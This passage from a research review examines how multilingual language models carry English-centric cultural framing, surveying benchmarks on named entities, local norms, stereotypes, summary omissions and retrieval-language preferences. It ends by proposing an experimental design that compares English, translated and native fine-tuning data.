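One response to these objections is to score free text against survey data. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) does this for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as a conflict between a career and one's parents. LLM judges rate each reply from strongly collectivist to strongly individualist, and the paper compares the ratings with how people in the user's country answered a related survey question. This is much closer to real use, but the survey questions match the dilemmas only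 loosely. For instance, the paper compares advice about an arranged marriage with the country's attitude to divorce. The judges also see the name of the country, so their associations with India or Germany could influence the ratings.

### Which foods, books and people a model names

Counting the things a model names avoids some of these problems, because the model can write freely and nobody has to turn its opinion into a number. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for short texts in 13 languages about food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport in 19 countries and regions. When one model described a person from China having dinner, the Chinese text named three dishes, including Peking duck, the English text named Peking duck and stir-fried vegetables, and the Arabic text mentioned only rice and grilled meat.

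To compare such texts without translating them, the method links each named thing to Wikidata, a public database that gives every entry one identifier in all languages:

1. GPT-4o mini picks out the relevant names in a text and labels how specific each one is. "Kung Pao chicken" is a dish, while "vegetable" is only a class of ingredients.
2. A program looks for each name in Wikidata in the language of the prompt, and then in English if it finds nothing.
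3. If several entries match, the program follows Wikidata's categories upward and keeps an entry that leads to the right topic. "Lemon" can be a fruit or a film, for example, and only the fruit leads to food.
4. The program retrieves the country of origin, or the nationality of an author or performer.

Zhao and colleagues calculate four measures from the results. *Diversity* is the number of different things named. *Granularity* is their average level of detail. *Culture specificity* is the share that belong to the country in the prompt. *Culture consensus* compares two languages:

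$$\text{consensus}(A,B) = \frac{|Q_A \cap Q_B|}{|Q_A \cup Q_B|}$$

Here $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the sets of Wikidata entries that the model named in languages $A$ and $B$.

The paper illustrates the measures with nine texts about a person from the United States reading a favorite book. The three English texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once. The German ones mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. The Chinese ones mention *In Search of Lost Time*, *Pride and Prejudice* and an unnamed science fiction novel. Applying the definitions gives these values:

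| Measure | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Granularity | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Culture specificity | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

English and German have one book in common out of four, so their consensus is 0.25. (The paper's own illustration gives a specificity of 0.33 for Chinese and a consensus of 0.5, which don't follow from its definitions.)

Zhao and colleagues found that the models generally showed more cultural awareness in English, and suggest that English prompts are better at activating cultural knowledge. A Turkish speaker could therefore get a vaguer text about Turkey than an English speaker would. But a vague or inaccurate text isn't necessarily English-centric. The Chinese texts in the example wrongly show an American reading French and English novels, which aren't American references.

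Neutral prompts, which mention no country and use no typical local name, are the most useful for detecting an English-centric default. A researcher could count how often Turkish texts about an unspecified person include American music or food, and compare that with what people in Turkey listen to and eat. The four measures don't cover these local habits, since Wikidata records where a song comes from but not who listens to it.

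Stereotyped answers can also score high on specificity. In the survey study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, one Gemini model, asked for an ideal job as a Dutch person, described leading bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. Nearly all the details are Dutch, but few Dutch readers would recognize their own lives in that answer.

Wikidata's coverage could also distort the results. A search of Wikidata for another benchmark, Camellia, found 253 Indian dishes listed in Hindi but only 24 in Malayalam. If a text names a local dish with no entry, the method can't link it and doesn't count it. Because the program falls back on English names, things with an English entry are easier to match, which might make a model look more knowledgeable in English than it is.

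### Local and Western names in Asian languages

For *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) filled such gaps by also extracting names from web pages and having native speakers check the names. They collected 19,530 names in nine Asian languages (authors, dishes, drinks, first names, places and sports clubs) and labeled each as local or Western. They also took 2,173 passages from social media and removed the name from each, as in a Korean post meaning "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try [blank]".

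The test fills a blank in each passage with local and Western names and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. In passages where only a local name makes sense, four large open models gave the Western name a higher probability in 30 to 40 percent of cases. Chance would give about 50 percent, so these models usually favored the local name but made many errors. Other passages, such as "I'm definitely eating [blank] today", suit names from any culture, so they can show whether a model favors local or Western names when the text doesn't call for either.

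The test counts anything from Europe or North America, including Mexico, as "Western", such as lasagna in Urdu or the name Valentina in Chinese. It can therefore detect a preference for foreign things over local ones, but it can't show whether the model defaults to English-speaking culture or to Italian or Spanish culture.

Camellia extends CAMeL, a 2024 Arabic benchmark by some of the same researchers. CAMeL tested models on filling gaps in Arabic posts, writing stories and judging sentiment. The models often favored names associated with the West, and handled them better than Arab names. Bagheri Nezhad's review notes that this preference appeared even in models trained only on Arabic.

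The preference can therefore arise without English examples. A multilingual assistant learns from similar Arabic text, so when it names a Western dish in Arabic, English supervision may have strengthened the preference but did not necessarily create it.

### Unspoken norms

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models point out local sensitivities that the user doesn't ask about, which is different from testing whether they know facts such as the name of a local dish. In one scenario, the user mentions throwing away bread, which people in Turkey consider disrespectful, but only as a detail of a larger task. A model that helps with the task without mentioning the bread has made an omission that Turkish readers could notice. The benchmark is one of the few tests that measure such omissions directly.

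The benchmark has 100 such scenarios for each of ten countries, in the country's main language. Two native speakers per country reviewed and ranked them. An LLM judge, which agreed with human annotators in 88 percent of cases, decides whether each reply recognizes the sensitivity:

$$\text{cultural sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{relevant replies that recognize the sensitivity}}{\text{all relevant replies}}$$

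The researchers also tested short messages that contained little besides the problematic plan. The table compares the two for some of the ten leading models.

| Model | Short message | Detail in a larger task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9% | 25.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8% | 11.5% |
| Average of ten models | 83.2% | 49.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did about equally well on the short messages but very differently on the larger tasks. A test of cultural knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. Most of the models have evidently learned most of the norms, so many of the omissions come from failing to apply them. Length and distracting details probably explain part of the gap, since they make a task harder in any culture.

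For seven of the countries, Choi and colleagues also gave the models English versions of the scenarios. The average rates were almost identical, at 47.48 percent in the local languages and 47.54 percent in English. But the local language gave better results in Spain, France and Germany, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, while English gave better results in Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan, by 1.3 to 4.2 points.

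Choi and colleagues suggest that much of the commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing and area studies, is in English, so English prompts might draw out that knowledge better. They rightly treat the pattern as only suggestive. A split this clean between three European and four other countries would occur by chance about one time in 35, but that calculation considers only the direction of each difference, so a gap of 0.9 points counts as much as one of 6.3.

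If the explanation is right, it complicates the idea of English-centric framing. An English source on Korean funerals may be accurate and useful, and a model that draws on it could serve Korean users better than one limited to its Korean training text, though it would present the subject from an outsider's perspective. The sensitivity rate can't detect this perspective because it measures only whether the model identified the problem, not how it explained it.

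The models did best on American scenarios, averaging 69.5 percent, and worst on Indian ones, averaging 37.7 percent. This fits an English-centric account, but the scenarios differ from country to country and the Indian ones may be harder. OpenAI's o3-deep-research found the benchmark's sensitivities by searching the web, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios. Norms that are hard to find online may be missing, in which case the rates are too high.

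Models built for particular countries or languages can still miss what speakers of the local language would find offensive. Among 27 such models, the highest rate was 30.0 percent, from the Korean model EXAONE, compared with an average of 59.8 percent for the leading models on the same Korean scenarios. Most of the local models scored below 15 percent. Their low scores don't show that local training data is useless, because they are generally much smaller than the leading models, and the larger local models did better than the smaller ones.

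### Tone in translated e-mails

A message can also offend people through its tone, even if its facts are right. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, studied this with five workplace e-mails by American employees, such as a request for a longer deadline. They illustrate the difference in norms with a question about whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American who can't finish in time might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might reply that it is possible and expect the other person to infer the doubt.

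GPT-4.5 translated the e-mails into Japanese with three different prompts. The first only asked for a translation, the second named a Japanese colleague as the recipient, and the third explained the norms of Japanese business communication. The researchers coded how formal, direct and softened each translation was, and 50 native speakers rated its tone and how likely they would be to do what it asked. Prompts tailored to the culture could make the translations fit Japanese norms better.

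This design tests how a model writes, which a value survey does not measure. Tenzer and colleagues point out that a model might endorse respect for hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write a blunt e-mail to a manager. The judgment of the people who would receive the text is also a better standard than a country's average on a survey.

However, the study used one model, one language pair and only five e-mails. The American directness was already in the source text, so its presence in the translations could reflect either faithful translation or an American default in the model. To test for such a default, researchers could prompt a model in Japanese to write the e-mail from scratch and have Japanese readers compare it with one written by a Japanese employee.

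### Why translated tests can miss local bias

Researchers often test models in other languages by translating an English benchmark. This keeps the questions comparable across languages, but it also keeps the topics chosen for the English version. A bias test from the United States may leave out Japanese stereotypes about regional dialects or rank. For *JUBAKU*, Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) therefore had native speakers write a Japanese test from scratch.

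Each item is a short conversation with two possible replies, only one of which relies on a stereotype. In one item, a student called Toshiki Sato wants to greet a white exchange student. The biased reply suggests greeting the exchange student in English, although nothing in the conversation indicates that the newcomer speaks it. The other reply suggests Japanese.

The researchers gave JUBAKU to nine models, most of them built for Japanese. On average, the models chose the unbiased reply 23 percent of the time, with scores ranging from 13 to 33 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Japanese annotators scored 91 percent. On three Japanese tests adapted from English ones, the same models typically scored from just over 50 to more than 80 percent. A developer who used only those tests would have had little reason to worry about the stereotypes in JUBAKU.

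The size of the gap is misleading, though, because JUBAKU and the translated tests differ in more than their origin. JUBAKU's writers kept an item only if GPT-4o chose the biased reply, and they could revise and retry a failed item up to three times. This favors items that mislead models, and edits designed to fool GPT-4o also lowered other models' scores. To find out how much of the gap comes from Japanese content, Shiotani and colleagues would have to select items from a translated test in the same way.

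JUBAKU also measures a fault that differs from English-centric framing. The assumption that a white visitor speaks English is a stereotype in Japan, and a model could learn it from Japanese text. Making a model's answers more typical of its Japanese sources might therefore raise its score on a test of local references but lower its score on JUBAKU.

Judging by the number of revisions, GPT-4o was harder to mislead on race and religion than on ethnicity and region. Shiotani and colleagues think its safeguards are stronger in the more sensitive areas. Race and religion are also prominent in American debates about bias, so English safety training could have produced the difference, although the experiment doesn't test this. Whatever the cause, even a perfect score on a translated test gives no information about regional stereotypes if the test has no items about them.

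## Audits of summaries and of answers drawn from documents

A researcher can compare a summary with its source and list what the model added, reframed or dropped. The researcher can't do this with an answer to an open question about family life in Turkey, because good answers could differ in almost every detail.

A short summary has to leave out most of a long article, so an omission is a fault only if informed readers would have kept the missing point. The language of the summary also matters, because an English summary of an Urdu article can misrepresent Pakistan to foreign readers but doesn't test what models tell people who read Urdu.

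### Urdu newspaper archives

Khanum and Bashir (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how AI tools summarize old Pakistani newspapers for researchers. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 on 120 Urdu articles from 1947 onward about religion, regional politics and civil-military relations. They identified four kinds of distortion, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Distortion | Invented example |
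|---|---|
| Omission of politically or religiously relevant information | A report on a rally no longer mentions that the authorities had banned it |
| Loss of culturally encoded meaning | *Shaheed* ("martyr") becomes "soldier who died" |
| Factual distortion | The summary gives the wrong year for an election |
| Reversed evaluation | An editorial's sarcastic praise of a minister becomes real praise |

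Three of the four can change a frame in Entman's sense even if every name and date is right. The example about the banned rally leaves out part of the problem, the one about the soldier leaves out an honor, and the one about the editorial leaves out its moral judgment.

Distortion was much more common in articles from before 1990. Khanum and Bashir attribute this to errors in the scanned text and to the lack of early Urdu journalism in training data, and the wider problem to the dominance of English data. But a model will distort garbled text in any language. Retyping some of the old articles and summarizing them again would show how much the scans contributed, and summarizing equally bad scans of English-language Pakistani newspapers would show how much was due to Urdu. Their abstract reports neither comparison, gives no rates for the four distortions, and doesn't explain how they coded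 the summaries. It mentions a "translated version" of the source, which suggests the summaries were in English. The study is therefore most useful as a list of faults to look for.

### What overlap scores miss

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so most studies use automatic scores. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share. BERTScore turns words into vectors and compares them, so a synonym can count as a match.

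*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates the weakness of both with a made-up debate. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The last column of the table shows the paper's alternative, which scores each speaker separately and averages the scores.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BERTScore by speaker |
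|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard scores rank the accurate paraphrase last, below a summary that swaps two people's opinions. By the same logic, a summary that copied an Urdu editorial's words but reversed its stance could outscore one that expressed the stance correctly in new words. Scoring by speaker moves the paraphrase up to second place, but only 0.06 ahead of the swapped version, so this score still depends heavily on wording.

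Overlap scores may be even less reliable outside English. *Re-evaluating evaluation for multilingual summarization* describes a pilot study that compared standard scores with human judgments in English, Chinese and Indonesian. Raters chose between pairs of summaries on four dimensions, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which rank competitors by their results against each other. The standard scores were unreliable measures of quality, especially in Chinese and Indonesian.

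When an audit compares languages, a low score in Indonesian may mean that the summary is poor or that the scoring method works badly in that language.

### Speakers in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues applied their measure to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and a small version of Gemma 3, summarized every debate in English twice, once from the official translation and once from the original multilingual transcript.

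Another model, Qwen3, then extracted everything a summary attributed to each speaker, and BERTScore measured how similar this was to the speaker's original speech. Speakers left out of the summary scored zero. Three experts checked the extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent accurate.

A member's place in the speaking order mattered more than the member's language. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published regression implies a score of about 0.46 for the first speech in a debate, 0.18 for one in the middle and 0.22 for the last. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't significantly change this pattern.

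A step-by-step method worked better. The model first summarized each speech by issue, position, argument and proposal, then combined each of these categories across speeches and wrote the final summary from the results. The implied scores for Claude Sonnet 4 became 0.38, 0.26 and 0.28. Speakers in the middle were represented better, but some of the improvement in balance came from representing the first speaker less well.

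This gives researchers another possible cause to rule out when they find an omission. In the invented Turkish article about a school, the failed earthquake inspection came in the last sentence. A model could drop that fact because of its position, even if English labels had not taught the model to favor openings.

Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles also scored lower. Cunningham and colleagues expected this gap to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it didn't. They suggest that the translations had already lost information, because the parliament often translates through an intermediate language.

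The measure could also have produced the gap. The researchers compared each summary with the speech in its original language, even when the model had summarized an English translation. They therefore compared English with English for an English speaker, but would have compared English with Estonian for an Estonian speaker, using vectors from a model that probably handles Estonian less well. Equally good summaries could then get different scores, and translating the debate first wouldn't remove the difference. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that multilingual vectors have limits for such languages. Scoring the summaries against the English translations as well would have shown how much this matters. Without that check, the result is weak evidence that the models neglected these speakers.

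The party results show how a summary can favor one side without including anything false. BERTScore recall measures how much of a speech the summary covers, and precision measures how much of what it attributes to the speaker is supported by the speech. Claude's summaries had higher recall for left-of-center parties, so they included more of what those members said. Microsoft's Phi-4 showed the same lean, but only after the step-by-step method had stopped it from leaving out most of the speakers in the middle. The experiment provides no evidence linking this lean to English sources, which cover the whole political range.

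### Changing only the person in the text

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, used a simpler control, changing only the person the document described. They started with 70 requests, such as for a mortgage or a work visa, each with arguments for and against approval. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, and gave the requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and in Dutch translation.

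A program then masked any words in the summaries that revealed who the applicant was, and the researchers repeated the yes-or-no decision on the masked text. If summaries of the same request led to systematically different decisions, the model must have selected or worded the arguments differently depending on the applicant.

They found very little bias of this kind. The main exception was a difference by age in GPT-3.5's English summaries. Yet when the same models decided on the full requests directly, they clearly favored women, younger people and African Americans. A model can evidently have a bias that affects its decisions but barely affects its summaries, so good results on summaries are weak evidence that its advice is unbiased.

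The decisions may also reflect American priorities. The table shows estimates for Dutch prompts that stated the applicant's background. Positive numbers mean the model was more likely to approve the request than if the applicant was European American.

| Background | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Moroccan | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Turkish | −0.19 | 0.08 |

An estimate of 0.41 means the odds of a "yes" are about 50 percent higher, and an estimate of 0.08 means they are about 8 percent higher. In Dutch, the models gave the largest advantage to African Americans, even though people of Turkish and Moroccan background are among the main minorities in the Netherlands. English safety training that concentrates on American discrimination could cause this. However, when only a name indicated the applicant's background, the estimates for African Americans fell to 0.06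 and 0.05. The models may have been responding to the label more than to the person, and the experiment doesn't test where they learned to do so.

### Instructions in different languages

A summary also depends on the instructions a developer gives the model, which users often can't see. Roya Pakzad's essay *Don't Trust the Salt* covers summarization, safety in several languages and guardrails, programs that check a model's input or output against a written policy. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader took its point to be that hidden instructions can bias a summary. Another cited a 36 to 53 percent difference in scores from switching the policy's language. These figures are secondhand and appear to describe guardrail scores, not how much the summaries changed.

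*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes related tests in which native speakers rated model responses to 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Recurring faults included unsafe referrals, missing disclaimers and stereotyped assumptions. The project used these faults to write guardrail policies in English and Farsi. The guardrails produced different scores with the English and Farsi policies, even though the content was the same. Guardrails that worked from the text alone also often approved responses they couldn't verify, for instance when they couldn't look up whether an aid organization exists.

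When an LLM judge audits summaries, the language of its instructions may affect its scores. Suppose a judge with Farsi instructions finds more omissions in Farsi summaries than a judge with English instructions finds in English ones. The summarizer may be worse in Farsi, or the Farsi instructions may make the judge stricter. Scoring the same summaries with both sets of instructions would help distinguish these explanations.

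### How the choice of documents can set the frame

Many assistants search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds documents and ranks them. The model then reads the top few and writes an answer, often with citations. Each step changes how much influence each document has on the answer.

In an invented example, a user in Dhaka asks in Bangla why this year's floods were so severe. The search returns English reports in which aid agencies stress climate change and call for foreign funding, and Bangla news reports in which journalists stress neglected embankments and blame the local water authority. If the model relies on the English reports, its fluent Bangla answer presents climate change as the cause and foreign aid as the remedy. Every sentence in that answer could be true and have a source. If the model relied on the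 Bangla reports instead, the answer would present neglected embankments as the cause and hold the local water authority responsible.

English-centric framing can therefore arise even when the model's own assumptions about Bangladesh have not changed. A test that asks the model about floods without giving it documents would miss this framing.

*Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2025) looked for such preferences in both the search and the writing. In both steps, the systems favored information in the language of the question. When no document was in that language, the models favored documents in high-resource languages, which have plentiful text and tools. There was bias on both factual questions and questions of opinion. For the user in Dhaka, the first preference would bring in the Bangla reports. The second would matter most to people whose language has few documents online, because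 the frame would then often come from English documents.

### A preference for citing English sources

Real documents in different languages differ in content, so a model may cite English ones simply because they are better. To remove that explanation, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave models the same documents in different languages:

1. They took 270 English questions from a Reddit forum, together with relevant English documents for each, and machine-translated the documents into eight languages.
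2. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question, with a citation after every sentence.
3. They kept 792 sentences for which other models confirmed that the cited document was the right one.
4. They gave six open models each sentence up to the opening bracket of the citation and checked whether the most probable next token was the right document number.

The last step changed the language of the cited document and left everything else in English. The table shows how often three of the models chose the right document.

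| Language of the cited document | Aya 23 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Spanish | 49.1% | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| Korean | 42.2% | 77.5% | 69.2% |
| Bengali | 27.2% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 22.4% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

All six models did best when the document was in English. Accuracy fell by an average of 8 points for Spanish and 24 for Swahili, and the losses were largest when the document was in the middle of the context. The gap wasn't meaningfully related to translation quality, and a second translation system gave consistent results.

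Ki and colleagues call this a preference, but poor reading comprehension could also explain it. The question and the report were in English, so the model had to match an English sentence to a Swahili document. A model that reads Swahili badly would often fail at this even if it didn't favor English. Either problem would reduce the Swahili source's influence, but better Swahili training would fix only the comprehension problem.

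They also used the logit lens to find the layers at which Llama 3.1 8B's citations become fixed. The document numbers emerged at around layers 18 to 22, and wrong numbers rarely changed after that. There was no sign that the number of an English document appeared first and was then corrected, as happened in Llama 2 with the month when the Japanese school term starts.

The English preference mostly disappeared when the questions were in other languages. Ki and colleagues tested four arrangements, with the cited document and the remaining documents each in either English or the question's language. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the others were in English. By chance, this would happen in about 12. Accuracy was also usually higher in this arrangement than when every document was in the question's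 language, so a document may also benefit from being in a different language from the others.

That is good for the user in Dhaka, provided the search finds a Bangla report. *Linguistic Nepotism* is therefore mainly evidence that answers to English questions make too little use of foreign sources.

The researchers also tested whether a passage's language can outweigh its relevance. They paired each of 231 English questions with two Wikipedia passages, one that answered it and one on a similar topic that didn't. Citation accuracy was lower than with two English passages when only the relevant passage was in another language, and higher when only the irrelevant one was. They report a similar trade-off for questions in other languages. A model can therefore cite an irrelevant document in the favored language instead of a relevant one, although weak reading comprehension could again explain some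 of the errors.

### When the documents disagree

In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied documents whose contents differ. They paired Wikipedia articles in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali with the English articles on the same subjects, then wrote about 12,000 question-answer pairs about recent facts that the English articles lacked. To keep models from answering from memory, they used only facts from after each model's training cutoff, and only questions that the model got wrong without the documents.

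Each model received both articles and the same question in two languages. In the first condition, the English article lacked the fact. The five closed models, including GPT-5.5, recovered it about equally often whichever language the question was in. Three small open models recovered it 12 to 18 percentage points less often when the question was in English.

In the second condition, the researchers inserted a conflicting version of the fact, such as a different date or name, into the English article. The models now gave the original version more often when the question was in the language of the article that contained it, by an average of 55.7 points across all eight models.

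The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the English article had the original fact and the other article had the altered one. GPT-5.5 gave the original fact in 76.5 percent of its answers to English questions and 20.4 percent of its answers to the same questions in the other languages. The models were therefore following whichever document matched the language of the question, rather than favoring English as such.

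This is strong evidence against a universal English default, at least when a document in the user's language contains an answer. It also means that two people can ask the same question in different languages, get conflicting facts and never learn that the sources disagree. Relying on a document in the user's language isn't always better, as the study of Chinese state media showed. Often the best reply would report both versions, but the main measure only checks whether a reply matches the original fact.

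The conflicts were about facts such as dates, names and numbers, so the results can't show which frame a model would adopt. Two articles could agree on every date in a war and still blame different sides, and neither would contain a wrong fact for the test to detect.

### What could have caused the preferences

*Where's Waldo?* includes an experiment relevant to the role of post-training. The researchers fine-tuned the three small open models on a modest number of conflicts, rewarding the original fact even when the question was in English. The gap fell from about 60 points to between 0.3 and 4.3. Switching off eight attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that seemed to cause the preference reduced the gap by only about 5 points.

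A little fine-tuning can thus almost remove a model's tendency to follow the document in one particular language, but that doesn't show that earlier fine-tuning created the tendency. English-heavy pretraining would make English documents easier for the model to use, and fine-tuning on English example answers could teach it to cite English sources. Either cause would produce similar citations.

None of the studies of summaries or retrieved documents compares an English-supervised model with one that native speakers trained for the same task in the target language. The Urdu study appears to lack an English source for comparison, so the distortions it reports could come from old scans or from faults that the tools would show in any language. The parliamentary, Dutch and RAG studies include English, so they can measure differences between languages but cannot trace them to English supervision.

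## How to test for framing carried over from English supervision

The training experiments lack a good local standard for framing, which some audits have, but those audits can't vary the training. A research group with an open base model, some writers and some translators could vary the training and judge the outputs against a local standard in the same test.

### Three versions of one model

Suppose the target language is Turkish and the task is summarizing news. The researchers fine-tune three copies of one base model, with the same settings and the same number of examples:

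- The *English version* learns from English articles with summaries by English-speaking writers.
- The *translated version* learns from the same articles and summaries in Turkish translation.
- The *native version* learns from Turkish articles with summaries by writers in Turkey.

All three versions then summarize the same new Turkish articles.

| Comparison | What differs in the training examples | What a difference in the outputs shows |
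|---|---|---|
| English and translated | Language, plus any translation errors | The effect of the examples' language when their content stays the same |
| Translated and native | Content and authorship, plus any translation errors | The effect of English content when the language stays the same |
| English and native | Language, content and authorship | The overall effect of using English supervision instead of local supervision |

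If $E$, $T$ and $N$ are the scores of the three versions on some measure of English-centric framing, then

$$E - N = (E - T) + (T - N)$$

For example, the English version might omit 38 percent of the facts that matter to Turkish readers, the translated version 36 percent and the native version 30 percent. Of the 8-point gap between the English and native versions, 6 points would come from the content of the English examples and 2 from their language, so translating the data would close only a quarter of the gap.

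Earlier experiments used parts of this design. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared English with local supervision but had no translated version, while Han and colleagues used translated examples without a native version. A useful addition, suggested by Jinnai's four training sets, would be to translate the native examples into English and train a fourth version on them.

Matching the amount of data is easier than matching the subjects. If the English articles are about Congress and the Turkish ones are about the parliament in Ankara, the native version gets more practice with Turkish institutions. The comparison then mixes the effects of the subjects and the writers' judgment. This is realistic, because English supervision usually comes with English-language subjects. To isolate the writers' judgment, the researchers could have both groups summarize the same articles, each in their own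 language.

Translation can introduce errors, even when done by hand. Hasan and colleagues report that a validator revised 15 percent of CulturalNB's hand-translated passages. To check whether such errors affect the results, the researchers could also translate the native examples into English and back into Turkish, then train another version of the model on them. If it performs like the version trained on the original native examples, translation errors probably don't explain why the version trained on translated data performs worse.

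Finally, two training runs on identical data can produce different models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained each of their systems five times with different random seeds, because bias varied substantially between runs even when ordinary accuracy was stable. They combined the five by majority vote. Written summaries can't be combined by vote, so researchers would have to report every run.

### Items where the place matters and items where it doesn't

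The English version may just be worse at Turkish. To distinguish that from English-centric framing, the test needs both items where the right output depends on the place and items where it doesn't, like the two kinds of questions on the transfer-localization plane. A model that is only weak in Turkish should do worse on both.

In a question-answering test, a local question might ask where to register after losing a job, and a universal question might ask how vaccines work. Researchers should ask each local question both with and without the country's name, to distinguish wrong answers caused by defaulting to another country from those caused by missing local knowledge.

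To remove clues about place, Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, took out local terms and the names of countries, statutes and agencies, until only phrases such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression" remained. This works well for finding assumptions, but people rarely write to an assistant that way, so a test of framing should use full questions from users in Turkey.

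To separate the facts that matter locally from those that matter everywhere, several readers in Turkey list the facts that a good summary of each article should include, and English-speaking readers do the same from a translation. For a report on a collapsed building, both groups might list the number of deaths, but perhaps only the Turkish readers would list that the building had been covered by an amnesty for unlicensed construction.

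| Who listed the fact | Role in the test |
|---|---|
| Only the readers in Turkey | Local fact, which an English-centric summary would tend to omit |
| Both groups | Comparison fact, which shows how much the model omits in general |
| Only the English-speaking readers | Foreign priority, which an English-centric summary would tend to include |

The last row helps identify the direction of the change. A version that drops local facts and adopts foreign priorities has become more English-centric. A version that only drops local facts may have become worse at selecting information.

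The readers should finish their lists before anyone sees the models' summaries. None of them should have written the native examples, because the native version could then do well just by learning their personal preferences.

Speakers of the same language also differ from one another. For MAKIEval, Zhao and colleagues had Spanish speakers from both Latin America and Europe check the Spanish prompts. Bagheri Nezhad cites a survey of 105 cultural benchmarks, which found that they focus heavily on majority populations and dominant languages. In Turkey, Kurdish readers or supporters of different parties may want different facts, so the researchers should report the facts that only some readers want instead of keeping only the majority's list.

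### Frame codes for more than one country

A summary can include every important fact and still give the wrong cause, an error researchers can't detect with a fact list. To detect it, they need frame codes, written definitions that let different people classify a text's frame the same way.

The best-known multilingual example comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in which teams build systems for the same language task. In Task 3 of the 2023 competition, systems had to identify the category, frames and persuasion techniques of online news articles in nine languages. The frame codes were adapted from the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of American news articles with 15 codes, such as *Economic*, *Morality* and *Crime and Punishment*. The original codebook covered American debates about immigration, tobacco and same-sex marriage.

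Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, report that about 40 annotators marked persuasion techniques in the task's data. They worked on roughly 1,600 articles in six languages, with 60 pages of guidelines. At least two people annotated each article independently, then discussed their differences with a more experienced curator. Finally, the team checked whether nearly identical passages had the same labels.

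Before the curators stepped in, the annotators' agreement on persuasion techniques was only 0.342 on Krippendorff's alpha. That figure shouldn't be cited as agreement on frames. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) points out that the task reported no agreement figure for frames.

To test whether the American codes work elsewhere, Daffara and colleagues hired a Brazilian and a Portuguese student to code 300 articles from a Brazilian news site. The students discussed unclear cases after each of four rounds. Their final agreement on each article's main frame was 0.78, whereas agreement in the American corpus never exceeded 0.70.

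Two coders can agree well even when their codes miss what matters locally. The students using the American codes never chose *Cultural Identity* and used six other codes fewer than 20 times each. When no specific code suited a Brazilian issue, they tended to fall back on a general one such as *Economic*, which makes agreement easier.

One headline was about an adjustment to *bolsas*, meaning scholarships. The Brazilian student knew that access to scholarships is a major issue in Brazil and coded the article as policy. The Portuguese student took the word to mean the stock exchange and coded the article as economic. Coders therefore need to know the country as well as the language.

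*Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) proposes that specialists in each language community help write the codes, based on Entman's four parts of a frame. For the Turkish test, readers could record the usual problems, causes, moral judgments and remedies in local coverage of a subject. English-speaking readers could do the same with English coverage. For collapsed buildings, the codes for causes might include corrupt permits, poor construction and the strength of the earthquake.

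The researchers could then count how often each version's summaries use the codes that are common in English coverage but rare in Turkish coverage. A version shows English-centric framing if its summaries use these codes more often than the native version's do.

### Agreement between coders

Two people should code at least a sample of the summaries independently. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

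$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 summaries blames the government. Each finds blame in 10 summaries, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Because the frame is rare, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.44 despite the 90 percent agreement.

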